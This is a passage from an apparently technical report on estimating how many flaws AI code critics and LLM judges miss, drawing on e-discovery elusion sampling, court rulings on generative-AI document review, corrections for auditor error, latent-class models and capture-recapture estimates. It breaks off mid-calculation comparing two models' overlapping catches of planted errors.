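
Estimated from only the sample of unread documents, recall is 250,000/(250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. Estimated from all three samples, it is 225,000/605,000, or 37%. People had read and wrongly rejected most of the missing documents.

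This example is extreme, since reviewers would have to be wrong about 40% of the documents they rejected. But Forrest also cites a 2024 study of a real review by Grossman and four colleagues. In five comparisons, the elusion method gave recall figures 16 to 36 percentage points higher than samples that also covered the documents people had read. In one comparison, the elusion method gave 91% and the broader sample gave 55%. He also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample gave a recall of 100% and an expert's blind review of documents from the whole collection gave 64%.

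AI critics have a similar weak point. In the running example, people examined 1,200 flagged changes and confirmed 600. If 60 of the confirmed changes were sound, and 60 of the 600 unconfirmed ones contained a serious flaw that the critic hadn't described, recall would be 540/688, or 78% instead of 87%. An elusion sample can't reveal either mistake, so a complete audit has to sample the flagged changes too.

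Defenders of elusion sampling argue that it requires reading fewer documents. Bat-Leah estimates that her review would need a sample of about 5,000 documents from the whole collection to measure recall to within five percentage points, compared with 1,078 from the discard pile. This is a fair argument against taking a simple random sample of the whole collection. It's a weaker answer to Forrest, because Bat-Leah's calculation assumes that the attorneys judged every document they read with perfect accuracy.

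Grossman and Cormack propose a compromise that requires less reading. They would sample 400 documents that the review selected, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. The first two groups add 800 documents to the 1,600 in the elusion sample, which seems a reasonable amount of extra reading to detect errors as large as those in the 2024 study. Forrest says that study tested Relativity's elusion method, but even some people at Relativity now recommend a broader sample. Three of the five people who wrote the article by Ahmadia and colleagues work there, and the article's default is a single random sample of the whole collection.

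Some courts have agreed with the critics. In 2024, a court rejected Uber's proposal to check its document review with an elusion sample alone. In April 2025, the judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices rejected a similar proposal from a defendant, warning of "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". Both courts also required samples of the documents that people had read. These cases concerned software that learns from lawyers' decisions, but the same question has since come up with generative AI.

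### How lawyers validate generative-AI review

Generative AI can classify documents from written instructions, without first learning from examples labeled by lawyers. The leading US case is the LinkedIn dispute, where the magistrate judge's order was docketed on July 1, 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes LinkedIn's plan to have a language model make the final decision on whether each of 204,444 documents was relevant, and to have people check samples from each category of its decisions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role.

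The plaintiffs wanted error rates and the number of human reviewers as well as the elusion estimates. The judge refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency and because the parties' agreement required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using such a tool. She did not find that the review had high recall, and nobody had asked her to reject the model's role. The decision is therefore evidence of what lawyers must disclose, but it provides little evidence of how well the tool works.

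The plaintiffs also objected that LinkedIn used search terms to discard documents before applying the model. The judge allowed this, but a sample of the model's discards cannot show how many relevant documents the search terms removed. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if search terms, software and human reviewers each have a recall of 70%, the whole process has a recall of only 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Likewise, a company that sends only some code changes to its critic should also sample the others before it reports a recall for all its code.

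Parties can agree to share more. A week after the LinkedIn order, the same federal court approved such an agreement in *James v. Cerebras*, as eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports. The agreement requires a sample of the discard pile at 95% confidence, a maximum elusion of 3% and a log of changes to the AI's instructions. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes it as the first such agreement its author had seen that treats generative AI as a separate category of review.

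The Cerebras agreement is more transparent, but a 3% limit on elusion is a weak standard on its own. The critic that caught 20 of 100 flawed changes would pass easily. Requiring a minimum recall would be better.

Courts may still order disclosure without an agreement. DISCO, which sells e-discovery software, describes such an order in *FTC v. Uber*, issued two days after the LinkedIn order was signed. The FTC had specifically challenged the share of documents that Uber's older kind of review software identified as relevant, and the court made Uber hand over a sample of the irrelevant documents from the software's training set. The law firm WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want performance figures to negotiate for them before document review begins. Companies that use AI critics on their own code already hold the passed changes, so they can sample them without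 an agreement or a court order.

British practice seems a little more cautious. ComplexDiscovery reports that in December 2025 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI review in a case against Meta. The tribunal considered the technology generally appropriate when it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle the complexity of that case.

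Ahmadia and colleagues recommend two rounds of sampling. Lawyers first refine the AI's instructions on a small set of documents, then test them on a separate random sample of about 1,000 before running the AI on the whole collection. After the full review, they draw another sample, because the collection may have changed and people may have overruled some of the AI's decisions. They may also need to test again whenever someone changes the instructions or the underlying model. The AI's written explanations can help people spot mistakes, but Ahmadia and colleagues warn that they may not reflect how the AI reached its decision and can't replace sampling.

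A company could adopt the same schedule for a code critic. If auditors thoroughly checked 1,000 random changes before the critic went into service, they would find about 69 with serious flaws at the running example's prevalence, enough to estimate a recall of 87% to within about eight percentage points. The company could also run later versions of the critic on the same changes without another audit, as long as the people who write the critic's instructions never see those changes. Ahmadia and colleagues similarly advise that, in document review, the person who writes the instructions should know nothing about the test documents.

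## Correcting for auditors who also miss flaws

The 87% recall in the running example assumes that auditors found every serious flaw in the 600 passed changes they checked. The critic missed more flaws than estimated if the auditors overlooked some, and fewer if they called some sound changes flawed.

E-discovery has this problem too, but Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, explains that the senior lawyer in charge of a review decides what counts as relevant, so a junior reviewer who disagrees is in error. Nobody has that authority over whether code works. A change that wrongly deletes customer records is still broken if a senior engineer approves it. Companies also use critics partly because people can't judge the work reliably. Auditors no better than the human reviewers in the tests by McAleese and colleagues could easily miss the flaws the critic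 missed, and others too.

### Adjusting elusion for the auditors' errors

An auditor's sensitivity is the share of seriously flawed items in which the auditor finds a serious flaw. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items in which the auditor wrongly reports one. The changes that auditors call flawed are a mixture of real finds and false alarms:

observed elusion = sensitivity × true elusion + false-alarm rate × (1 − true elusion)

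Solving for true elusion gives:

true elusion = (observed elusion − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which medical researchers have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' work. Using it to correct an audit of the items a critic passed is a fairly direct adaptation.

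Suppose the auditors in the running example find 60% of flawed changes and never raise a false alarm. An observed elusion of 1% then implies a true elusion of 1.67% (1%/0.6), so the critic missed about 147 flawed changes and its recall is 80%. If the auditors also raise false alarms on 0.5% of sound changes, true elusion is about 0.84% ((1% − 0.5%)/(60% − 0.5%)) and recall is 89%. About three of the six flaws they reported would then be false alarms, and the three real ones would be 60% of the roughly five flaws in the sample.

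The table shows the corrected recall for other error rates, always with an observed elusion of 1%.

| Auditors' sensitivity | No false alarms | 0.5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 84% | 100% |
| 60% | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 86% | 92% | 100% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% would explain all six reported flaws by itself, so sensitivity would no longer make any difference. Small false-alarm rates matter this much because sound changes far outnumber flawed ones. If 88 of the 8,800 passed changes are flawed, auditors with a sensitivity of 60% who check all 8,800 would miss about 35 flaws. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, they would also wrongly flag about 44 of the 8,712 sound changes.

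Such a low false-alarm rate is also hard to measure. Evaluators would need hundreds of changes they knew to be sound, and even with 600, three false alarms would give a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1.5%. Corrected recall is 82% at the lower end of that interval, but at the upper end the formula gives a negative number of missed flaws.

Removing the false alarms is probably better than correcting for them. A second person can examine each of the six reported flaws, ideally by writing a test that makes the code fail. This takes little work because there are only six, though it may lower sensitivity slightly if the second person rejects a real flaw. Finding the flaws that auditors overlooked would take much more work, because somebody would have to reread the other 594 changes.

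Companies that use a language model as the auditor should be especially careful about false alarms. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) measured a model that checked whether answers contained required elements. It missed only 0.1% of the elements that were present but marked 10.4% of the absent ones as present. A code auditor with similar error rates would report almost 1,000 flawed changes in a set that contained 88. Five of the 130 checklist lines also accounted for 25 of the model's 85 errors, so an average error rate can be misleading for a particular kind of flaw.

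### Uncertainty after the correction

With a sensitivity of 60% and no false alarms, the correction widens the 95% interval for recall from 76–95% to 65–92%, even if that sensitivity is known exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity is only slightly higher than the false-alarm rate, because its denominator is then close to zero.

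*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reports no failures in a sample, the correction formula can't recover the true failure rate, and the paper concludes that any claim about that rate requires independent human data.

With human data on the auditors' sensitivity, a company can at least set an upper limit on true elusion. If the auditors find no flaws in a sample of 300 changes, observed elusion is at most about 1% by the rule of three. If their sensitivity is 60%, true elusion could be as high as 1.67%, and recall in the running example could be as low as 80%. If their sensitivity is 20%, true elusion could be as high as 5%, and recall could be as low as 58%.

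### Second looks at "flawless" answers

OpenAI's work on CriticGPT gives some evidence of how much a single human reviewer misses. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters separately rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

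The 24% and 6% rates come from different samples, so they don't show that critiques make reviewers four times as likely to notice a problem. The 24% covers only "flawless" answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers chosen without the critic. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers and the critic reports problems in 250. Reviewers with critiques would downgrade 60 of them (24% of 250). Reviewers without critiques who read all 1,000 would also downgrade 60 (6% of 1,000). The critic would have reduced the number of answers to read from 1,000 to 250 without revealing any more flaws.

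McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs can mislead people, so some of the downgrades may also be mistakes. A better experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same answers, show the critiques to only one group, and then check the disputed answers by a more reliable method. The existing figures still show that one person's "flawless" rating is not enough to establish that an answer is sound.

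### Disagreement between assessors in e-discovery

E-discovery researchers have studied reviewers' errors in more detail. Much of their evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems. In 2009, law students and contract attorneys judged nearly 50,000 documents against seven mock legal requests. Participating teams appealed 2,976 of these judgments to a senior lawyer, who overturned 89% of them.

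Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, examined a sample of the overturned judgments. Only about 5% of the documents were arguable, although they had expected most to be borderline. In most of the others, the first reviewer had plainly made a mistake. In one email, an employee wrote about shredding until 11 a.m., and a contract attorney marked it irrelevant to a request about document destruction.

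Because teams appealed so few judgments, Grossman and Cormack put the first reviewers' accuracy at around 95%, but the senior lawyers overturned 1,552 of the 5,386 "relevant" judgments. If the senior lawyers were right and there were no other errors, the first reviewers had a sensitivity of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. In the running example, auditors with these rates would report an elusion of 4.4% instead of the true 1%, and recall would seem to be 61% instead of 87%. These reviewers probably made more errors than they would have on ordinary documents, because the organizers had oversampled documents on which the search systems disagreed. But they may also have made errors that no team appealed, and nobody counted those.

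Senior lawyers make mistakes too. Grossman, who had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests, judged ten of her documents again without seeing her earlier rulings, and clearly gave the same ruling on only five. The ten were unusually difficult, because Cormack had already disagreed with her about them or found them arguable.

Clearer instructions may help auditors less than one would expect. Webber had two high-school interns judge documents from the same request, first with a short description and then with five pages of guidelines. The guidelines did not significantly improve the interns' agreement with each other or with the official rulings. Cohen's kappa between the interns was about 0.52 in both cases. When they later reviewed documents together, it rose to between 0.95 and 0.99, but their agreement with the official rulings was still below 0.7. The experiment was small, but it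 suggests that auditors who confer can agree closely without being nearly as accurate.

A critic that falls short of a recall target may not be at fault. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, point out that a search system can fall short because it missed important documents or marginal ones, or because the answer key was wrong. Trusting the most senior auditor doesn't solve this. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical tests, warn that treating a senior clinician as infallible biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

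### Estimating error rates from agreement

Latent-class models don't treat any reviewer as infallible. They assume that each item has a true but hidden state, here flawed or sound, and estimate every reviewer's error rates from the pattern of agreements. The best-known version is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, which typically works as follows:

1. The program makes an initial guess about which items are flawed, for instance by majority vote.
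2. It uses the guess to estimate prevalence and each reviewer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.
3. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is flawed, giving more weight to reviewers who seem accurate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The model assumes that auditors' errors are independent given whether a change is flawed. This means that a second auditor is no more likely than usual to miss a flaw that the first auditor missed.

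Even then, the data must contain at least as many independent frequencies as there are unknowns. One auditor provides only one frequency, the share of changes the auditor calls flawed, but there are three unknowns: prevalence, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate.

| Design | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 1 | 3 |
| Two auditors | 3 | 5 |
| Two auditors, two groups of items | 6 | 6 |
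| Three auditors | 7 | 7 |

The two-group design comes from Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). The groups must differ in prevalence, and each test must have the same error rates in both. Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using people from a school district (estimated prevalence 3%) and a sanatorium (72%). They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to these estimates.

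There is always a second solution, in which the sick and healthy groups are swapped and the tests are usually wrong. Researchers rule it out by assuming the tests are better than chance.

A company could try this with two auditors, using flagged changes as one group and passed changes as the other. The prevalence of flaws would differ greatly between the groups, but the auditors' error rates probably would too, because the flaws left in passed changes are those the critic missed. Most of the evidence about sensitivity would come from the flagged changes, where flaws are common and probably easier to see. The method would then overestimate the share of flaws the auditors find in passed changes. Code from two teams with different bug rates would be a safer choice if the teams make similar kinds of mistakes.

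Another method uses only the number of flaws that each auditor finds in each item, which could be useful when it is hard to tell whether two auditors described the same flaw. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that two independent inspectors' counts are enough to estimate both their detection rates and the average number of defects:

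first inspector's detection rate = covariance of the two counts / second inspector's average count

The covariance measures how much the counts rise and fall together. The formula assumes that the number of flaws per item follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The number is likely to vary more in real code, because a few complicated changes contain many flaws. If the variance is twice the mean, the estimated detection rates are twice the true rates.

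### When auditors make the same mistakes

Suppose three auditors check the same set of changes, 100 of which are flawed. In 60 of these, each auditor has an independent 90% chance of noticing the flaw. None of the auditors can recognize the flaws in the other 40, and there are no false alarms. Each auditor's true sensitivity is 54% (0.6 × 90%), but a latent-class model would estimate 60 flawed changes and 90% sensitivity. No one could detect this error from the verdicts alone, because all three auditors pass the other 40 flawed changes just as they pass sound ones.

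Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, give a real example with three hearing tests and 666 subjects. A reliable reference measurement was available, so they could check the model's estimates:

| | Sensitivity: model | Sensitivity: true | False alarms: model | False alarms: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| Test 2 | 76% | 62% | 13% | 36% |
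| Test 3 | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |

The tests tended to make the same errors, and the model treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It estimated that 54% of subjects had impaired hearing, when the true figure was 42%. For subjects who tested negative on all three tests, it estimated a 0.9% chance of impairment, but 23% of them were impaired.

With three tests, researchers can't check the independence assumption from the results, because the model has seven unknowns and can fit the seven frequencies even if the assumption is false. A fourth test lets them model some dependence. But Pepe and Janes cite work in which different models of dependence gave very different accuracy estimates for the same data, and they caution against using latent-class analysis in general. The method remains popular in medicine, so its use is disputed.

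If only two of three auditors make correlated errors, the model tends to overestimate that pair's accuracy and underestimate the third auditor's. It could then give the least weight to the one auditor who notices flaws the others miss.

### Latent-class models for AI judges

Researchers have recently applied these models to AI judges. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses the Dawid–Skene method to combine labels from two language models. Labels from two raters alone are not enough to identify the raters' error rates, so the study starts from 400 human labels and builds in an expectation that the language models are usually right. A company with only two auditors could use a similar set of trusted labels, although errors in those labels would carry over into the estimates.

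Another option is to ask the same model several times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) develops a statistical model of such repeated verdicts that allows them to be correlated. It also shows why a majority vote can fail. The smallest language model in its tests accepted 78.6% of wrong answers. If three of that model's verdicts were independent, the majority would accept a wrong answer 88% of the time. A latent-class model can still extract some information from these verdicts, because the language model accepts right answers even more often.

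Shared errors are a serious problem here too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that established ways of combining verdicts could not make up for correlated mistakes between models. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that measuring uncertainty by disagreement gives a unanimously wrong panel the same score as a unanimously right one. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without the independence assumption, the verdicts generally support only a range of possible values. For a critic's recall, such a range is probably more useful than a precise estimate based on an assumption nobody can check.

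### Measuring auditors with planted flaws

Evaluators can use planted flaws to measure sensitivity without relying on agreement. They add some changes that contain planted flaws to the audit sample, without telling the auditors which ones, and count how many of the flaws the auditors catch. They leave these changes out when they calculate elusion.

Evaluators should measure auditors' sensitivity on planted flaws that the critic missed, because those are the kind that remain in passed changes. Suppose evaluators plant 200 flaws and the critic catches 150. Auditors find 120 of those 150, but only 20 of the 50 that the critic missed. Their sensitivity is 70% on all the planted flaws and 40% on the ones the critic missed. If the auditors raise no false alarms, corrected recall in the running example is 83% using the first figure and 73% using the second. Fifty flaws is a small sample, so the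 95% interval for the 40% is wide, from about 26% to 55%. That corresponds to a recall of 64% to 79%, before allowing for the uncertainty in elusion.

The test can also change how auditors behave. Adding 50 flawed changes to a sample of 600 raises the share with flaws from about 1% to about 9%, and auditors may search harder when they find flaws more often. Evaluators could reduce this effect by spreading the planted flaws over a longer period of routine audits.

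Planted flaws don't measure the false-alarm rate, so auditors' reports still need a second check. Planted flaws also don't measure how often auditors miss kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant. If auditors find 60% of the planted flaws, but never recognize half of the natural flaws in passed changes and find 60% of the rest, their real sensitivity would be 30%. The critic's recall would then be 67%, not the 80% that the correction gives.

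## Estimating hidden flaws from the overlap between reviewers

In capture-recapture, two or more reviewers check the same work separately, and the number of flaws they find in common helps estimate how many they all missed. The method needs neither planted flaws, which can't measure how often reviewers miss kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant, nor a random audit, which is limited by the skill of its auditors. Biologists established it for counting animals, and software engineers have tried it since the 1970s. Applying it to AI critics is an adaptation, and the evidence so far suggests that it overestimates the share of flaws that critics find.

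### Pólya's proofreaders

Suppose two proofreaders, A and B, read the same text. A finds 30 errors and B finds 24, including 18 that A also found. A therefore caught 75% of B's errors. If A also caught 75% of all the errors in the text, there would be 40 in total (30 ÷ 0.75). Together, A and B found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so four would remain undetected.

Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces this argument to the mathematician George Pólya, who published it in the 1970s. Write N for the unknown number of errors, p for A's chance of catching an error and q for B's:

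1. A finds about a = pN errors.
2. B finds about b = qN errors.
3. If they work independently, both catch about c = pqN of the same errors.
4. Therefore ab/c = (pN × qN)/(pqN) = N, which here is 30 × 24/18 = 40.

Klazar proved that the estimate is usually close to the truth in a long text, provided the readers are independent and each has a fixed chance of catching any error. The guarantee is very cautious. If the readers catch 75% and 60% of errors, the text must contain about 53,000 errors to guarantee a 95% chance that the estimate is within 10% of the truth. By the usual approximation, about 85 errors are enough.

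A's estimated recall is c/b, the share of the flaws B found that A also found. Capture-recapture therefore measures A's recall on a list of flaws that another reviewer found. Like other tests that use such a list, it overestimates recall if both reviewers find the same flaws easy to spot.

For the 10,000 code changes in the running example, the company could run a second critic. Suppose people confirm a serious flaw in 480 of the changes it flags, including 384 of the original critic's 600 confirmed finds. The formula gives 600 × 480/384 = 750 flawed changes, so the original critic's recall is 80%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to search passed changes for flaws. Its 95% interval is about 78% to 82%, narrower than the 76% to 95% from the audit of 600 passed changes. But the interval accounts only for chance, and it can be badly wrong if the two critics tend to miss the same flaws.

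### Small counts and more than two reviewers

The basic formula fails if the reviewers have no finds in common, because it divides by zero. It also tends to overestimate the total when the counts are small. Chapman's correction, published in 1951, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

estimated total = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1 = (31 × 25)/19 − 1 = 39.8

The standard formula for its uncertainty gives a 95% interval of about 36 to 45 errors, so A's recall is between 66% and 83%.

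Webster and Kemp (2013) argue in *Estimating Omissions from Searches* that Chapman's formula often gives too low an estimate. They derived an exact average for searches that stop after a preset number of finds, assuming every possible total is equally likely beforehand. For the proofreaders, their formula gives 5.7 unseen errors instead of Chapman's 3.8. The difference is much larger when the overlap is small. If A and B shared only three errors, Chapman's formula would give 142 unseen errors and Webster and Kemp's 616. An overlap that small contains too little information for a useful estimate.

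With several reviewers, evaluators can count how many flaws exactly one reviewer found (f₁) and how many exactly two found (f₂). Chao's estimator uses these counts to estimate the number that nobody found:

unseen flaws = f₁²/(2f₂)

If most of the known flaws were each found by only one reviewer, there are probably many more that nobody has found. If most were found by two or more, the reviewers have probably found nearly all the flaws they can find.

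*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) uses the estimate to decide when to stop reading in document review. In one example, five machine-learning models searched 2,481 documents, 120 of which were relevant. After 500 decisions, they had found 92 relevant documents. Of these, 40 were found by only one model, 33 by exactly two, and 19 by three or more. The estimated total number of relevant documents is 92 + 40²/(2 × 33), or about 116, with a 95% interval from 103 to 145.

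Chao's estimator gives a lower bound on the number of unseen flaws when some flaws are harder to catch than others. If the number of reviewers who find a particular flaw follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the chance that nobody finds it is e^−λ, the chance that exactly one reviewer does is λe^−λ, and the chance that exactly two do is λ²e^−λ/2. If λ is the same for every flaw, f₁²/(2f₂) equals the expected number of unseen flaws. If λ varies, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number is at least this large.

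The Poisson assumption suits a large group of reviewers who each have a small chance of finding a given flaw. With only k reviewers, multiplying the formula's estimate of hidden flaws by (k − 1)/k keeps the result a lower bound. For the two proofreaders, f₁ and f₂ are both 18, so the estimated total is 45 without this factor and 40.5 with it.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The two-reviewer formula assumes that the reviewers err independently, every flaw is equally easy to catch, people match the finds correctly and every reported flaw is real. The table shows how false reports and matching mistakes would change the proofreading example. Every row has 40 real errors.

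| | A's reports | B's reports | In common | Estimated total | A's estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 75% |
| People overlook 4 matches | 30 | 24 | 14 | 51 | 58% |
| People wrongly match 3 pairs | 30 | 24 | 21 | 34 | 88% |
| Half of all reports are false, none of them shared | 60 | 48 | 18 | 160 | 38% |

People can remove most false reports by checking them, which is already needed to measure precision. They can avoid most matching problems by counting flawed items instead of flaws, as in the example with two code critics. Gadrich and Katriel's count-based method also avoids matching, but it needs more items to give an equally precise estimate.

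Unequal difficulty is harder to fix. Suppose that a set of answers contains 30 easy flaws, which each of two critics catches with a probability of 0.9, and 30 hard ones, which each catches with a probability of 0.1. The critics work independently:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Each critic finds | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Both find | 24.3 | 0.3 | 24.6 |
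| Neither finds | 0.3 | 24.3 | 24.6 |

The formula gives 30 × 30/24.6, or about 37 flaws. Each critic therefore seems to have a recall of 82%, although it found only half the flaws. The formula also implies that about one flaw remains unseen, when about 25 do.

The size of this error depends on whether the critics find the same flaws easy:

estimated total/true total = p̄q̄/(p̄q̄ + covariance)

Here p̄ and q̄ are the critics' average chances of catching a flaw. The covariance is positive if flaws easy for one critic tend to be easy for the other. In the example, the averages are 0.5 and the covariance is 0.16, so the estimate is 0.25/0.41, or 61%, of the true total. If one critic catches every flaw with the same probability, the covariance is zero and the formula works even if the other critic's chances vary from flaw to flaw.

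Evaluators could apply the formula to the easy and hard flaws separately. With average counts, this correctly gives 30 flaws in each group (27 × 27/24.3 and 3 × 3/0.3). But people rarely know in advance which flaws are hard, and two critics who each find three of the 30 hard flaws will usually have none in common, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

More reviewers help. If five critics with the same catch rates reviewed the answers, they would find about 42 of the 60 flaws, and Chao's estimator, with the correction for five reviewers, would give a total of about 58. This figure is based on average counts. A single set of reviews could give a very different estimate, because only two or three flaws would be found by exactly two critics.

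But Chao's estimator can't account for flaws that none of the critics can recognize. If the answers contained another 20 of these, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 58, but the true total would be 80. A flaw that each critic catches 10% of the time does contribute to the counts, because one of the critics will sometimes find it.

### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have tested these methods on human inspectors for decades. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to Mills, who planted artificial bugs in programs in 1972 and estimated the number of real bugs from the share of planted ones that testers found. In 1973, Basin used two testers instead and treated the bugs the first tester found as if they had been planted.

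In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to inspections of software designs, in which several people read the same document before a meeting. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said they did, but this is weak evidence, since inspectors who all missed the same defects would find a low estimate plausible.

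Briand and colleagues had a better test because they knew which defects the documents contained. Six to eight software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected each of eight versions of requirements documents, and each version had 15 to 29 defects. For each version, the researchers formed every possible team of a given size from its readers and compared each team's estimate with the known total.

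Estimates of the number of defects were far too low when teams were small. With two inspectors, three common estimators had median errors between −36% and −52%. With three inspectors, the median errors were between −28% and −34%. An underestimate of 45% would make a reviewer with 40% recall appear to have 73%. The true errors may have been larger, because the documents could have contained defects nobody knew about.

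With four or five inspectors, methods that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues recommend at least four inspectors and prefer the jackknife estimator. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of distinct defects found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of the k inspectors found. Chao's estimator had a similar typical error but sometimes gave extreme overestimates, especially with few inspectors.

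They also tried correcting the estimates for two and three inspectors using the average error on other documents, but this didn't work well. With two inspectors, it increased the variance two- to fourfold. It also left large underestimates in some documents and turned reasonable estimates into overestimates in others.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that capture-recapture underestimated the number of remaining faults because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. But Runeson and Wohlin later found overestimates in inspections of C programs, which they attributed to inspectors having already found nearly all the defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reviews the first decade of research and reports that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator, but that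 the field lacked experience using capture-recapture in practice.

Asking inspectors what share of the defects they found may work about as well as estimating it from their overlap. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' guesses had a median error of zero. This is surprising because people searching for legal documents badly overestimated their recall. Briand and colleagues still wanted an objective method, because nobody can check how an inspector arrived at a guess.

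AI models make it cheap to use four or more reviewers, which would be expensive with people. This seems to be the best argument for trying capture-recapture on AI critics. But AI models may share more blind spots than the NASA inspectors, who were separate people working alone.

### One hundred errors in psychology papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides a clear example of shared blind spots. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers, drawn from 62 types ranging from statistical mistakes to unsupported causal claims. The first set of errors was too easy for the models to detect, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting important text instead of inserting mistakes. Another language model judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked some of its decisions.

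| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
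| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review tools, and the rest are general models. The general models together caught 91 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Refine.ink caught the most errors that the best model missed, but it cost about $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents for the leading models.

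All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details (the study plan researchers file in advance) and a statement that the paper reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without this information, readers can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the favorable ones. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about it. This seems reasonable, but some sound papers lack such statements, so evaluators could disagree about whether every omission is a flaw.

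All 11 systems in the table missed the same seven errors out of 100, far more than independent reviewers would have. If each system missed errors independently at its own rate, the chance that all 11 would miss a particular error would be about 1 in 6,500, and the expected number missed by all of them would be about 0.02 out of 100. Some dependence isn't surprising, since several of the systems are versions of the same model, but the list also includes models from three companies.

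Without an answer key, an evaluator would have seen 93 errors and had no way to know that there were 100. Rerunning the same model wouldn't have helped either. Litvak ran the general models three times, and the repeat runs revealed no additional errors. If GPT-5.5 caught the same 71 errors in two runs, capture-recapture would give an estimated total of 71 errors and a recall of 100%.

The absolute scores are weaker evidence about recall on natural errors, because Litvak adjusted the difficulty after seeing how the models did. Litvak also didn't measure false positives or check all 100 errors by hand. He considers gaps of a few errors between systems meaningless, and a few bad entries in the answer key could matter a lot for a count as small as seven.

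### Comparing the formula with a known total

Litvak reports pooled totals but not how many of the same errors each pair of systems found. Song reports this overlap for two reviewers of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. One reviewer was Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material but reviewed it in a fresh session, and the other was GPT-5.4. Both saw only the finished work.

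Claude caught 56 errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64, with 35 in common. This makes it possible to check the formula:

estimated total = 56 × 64/35 = 102

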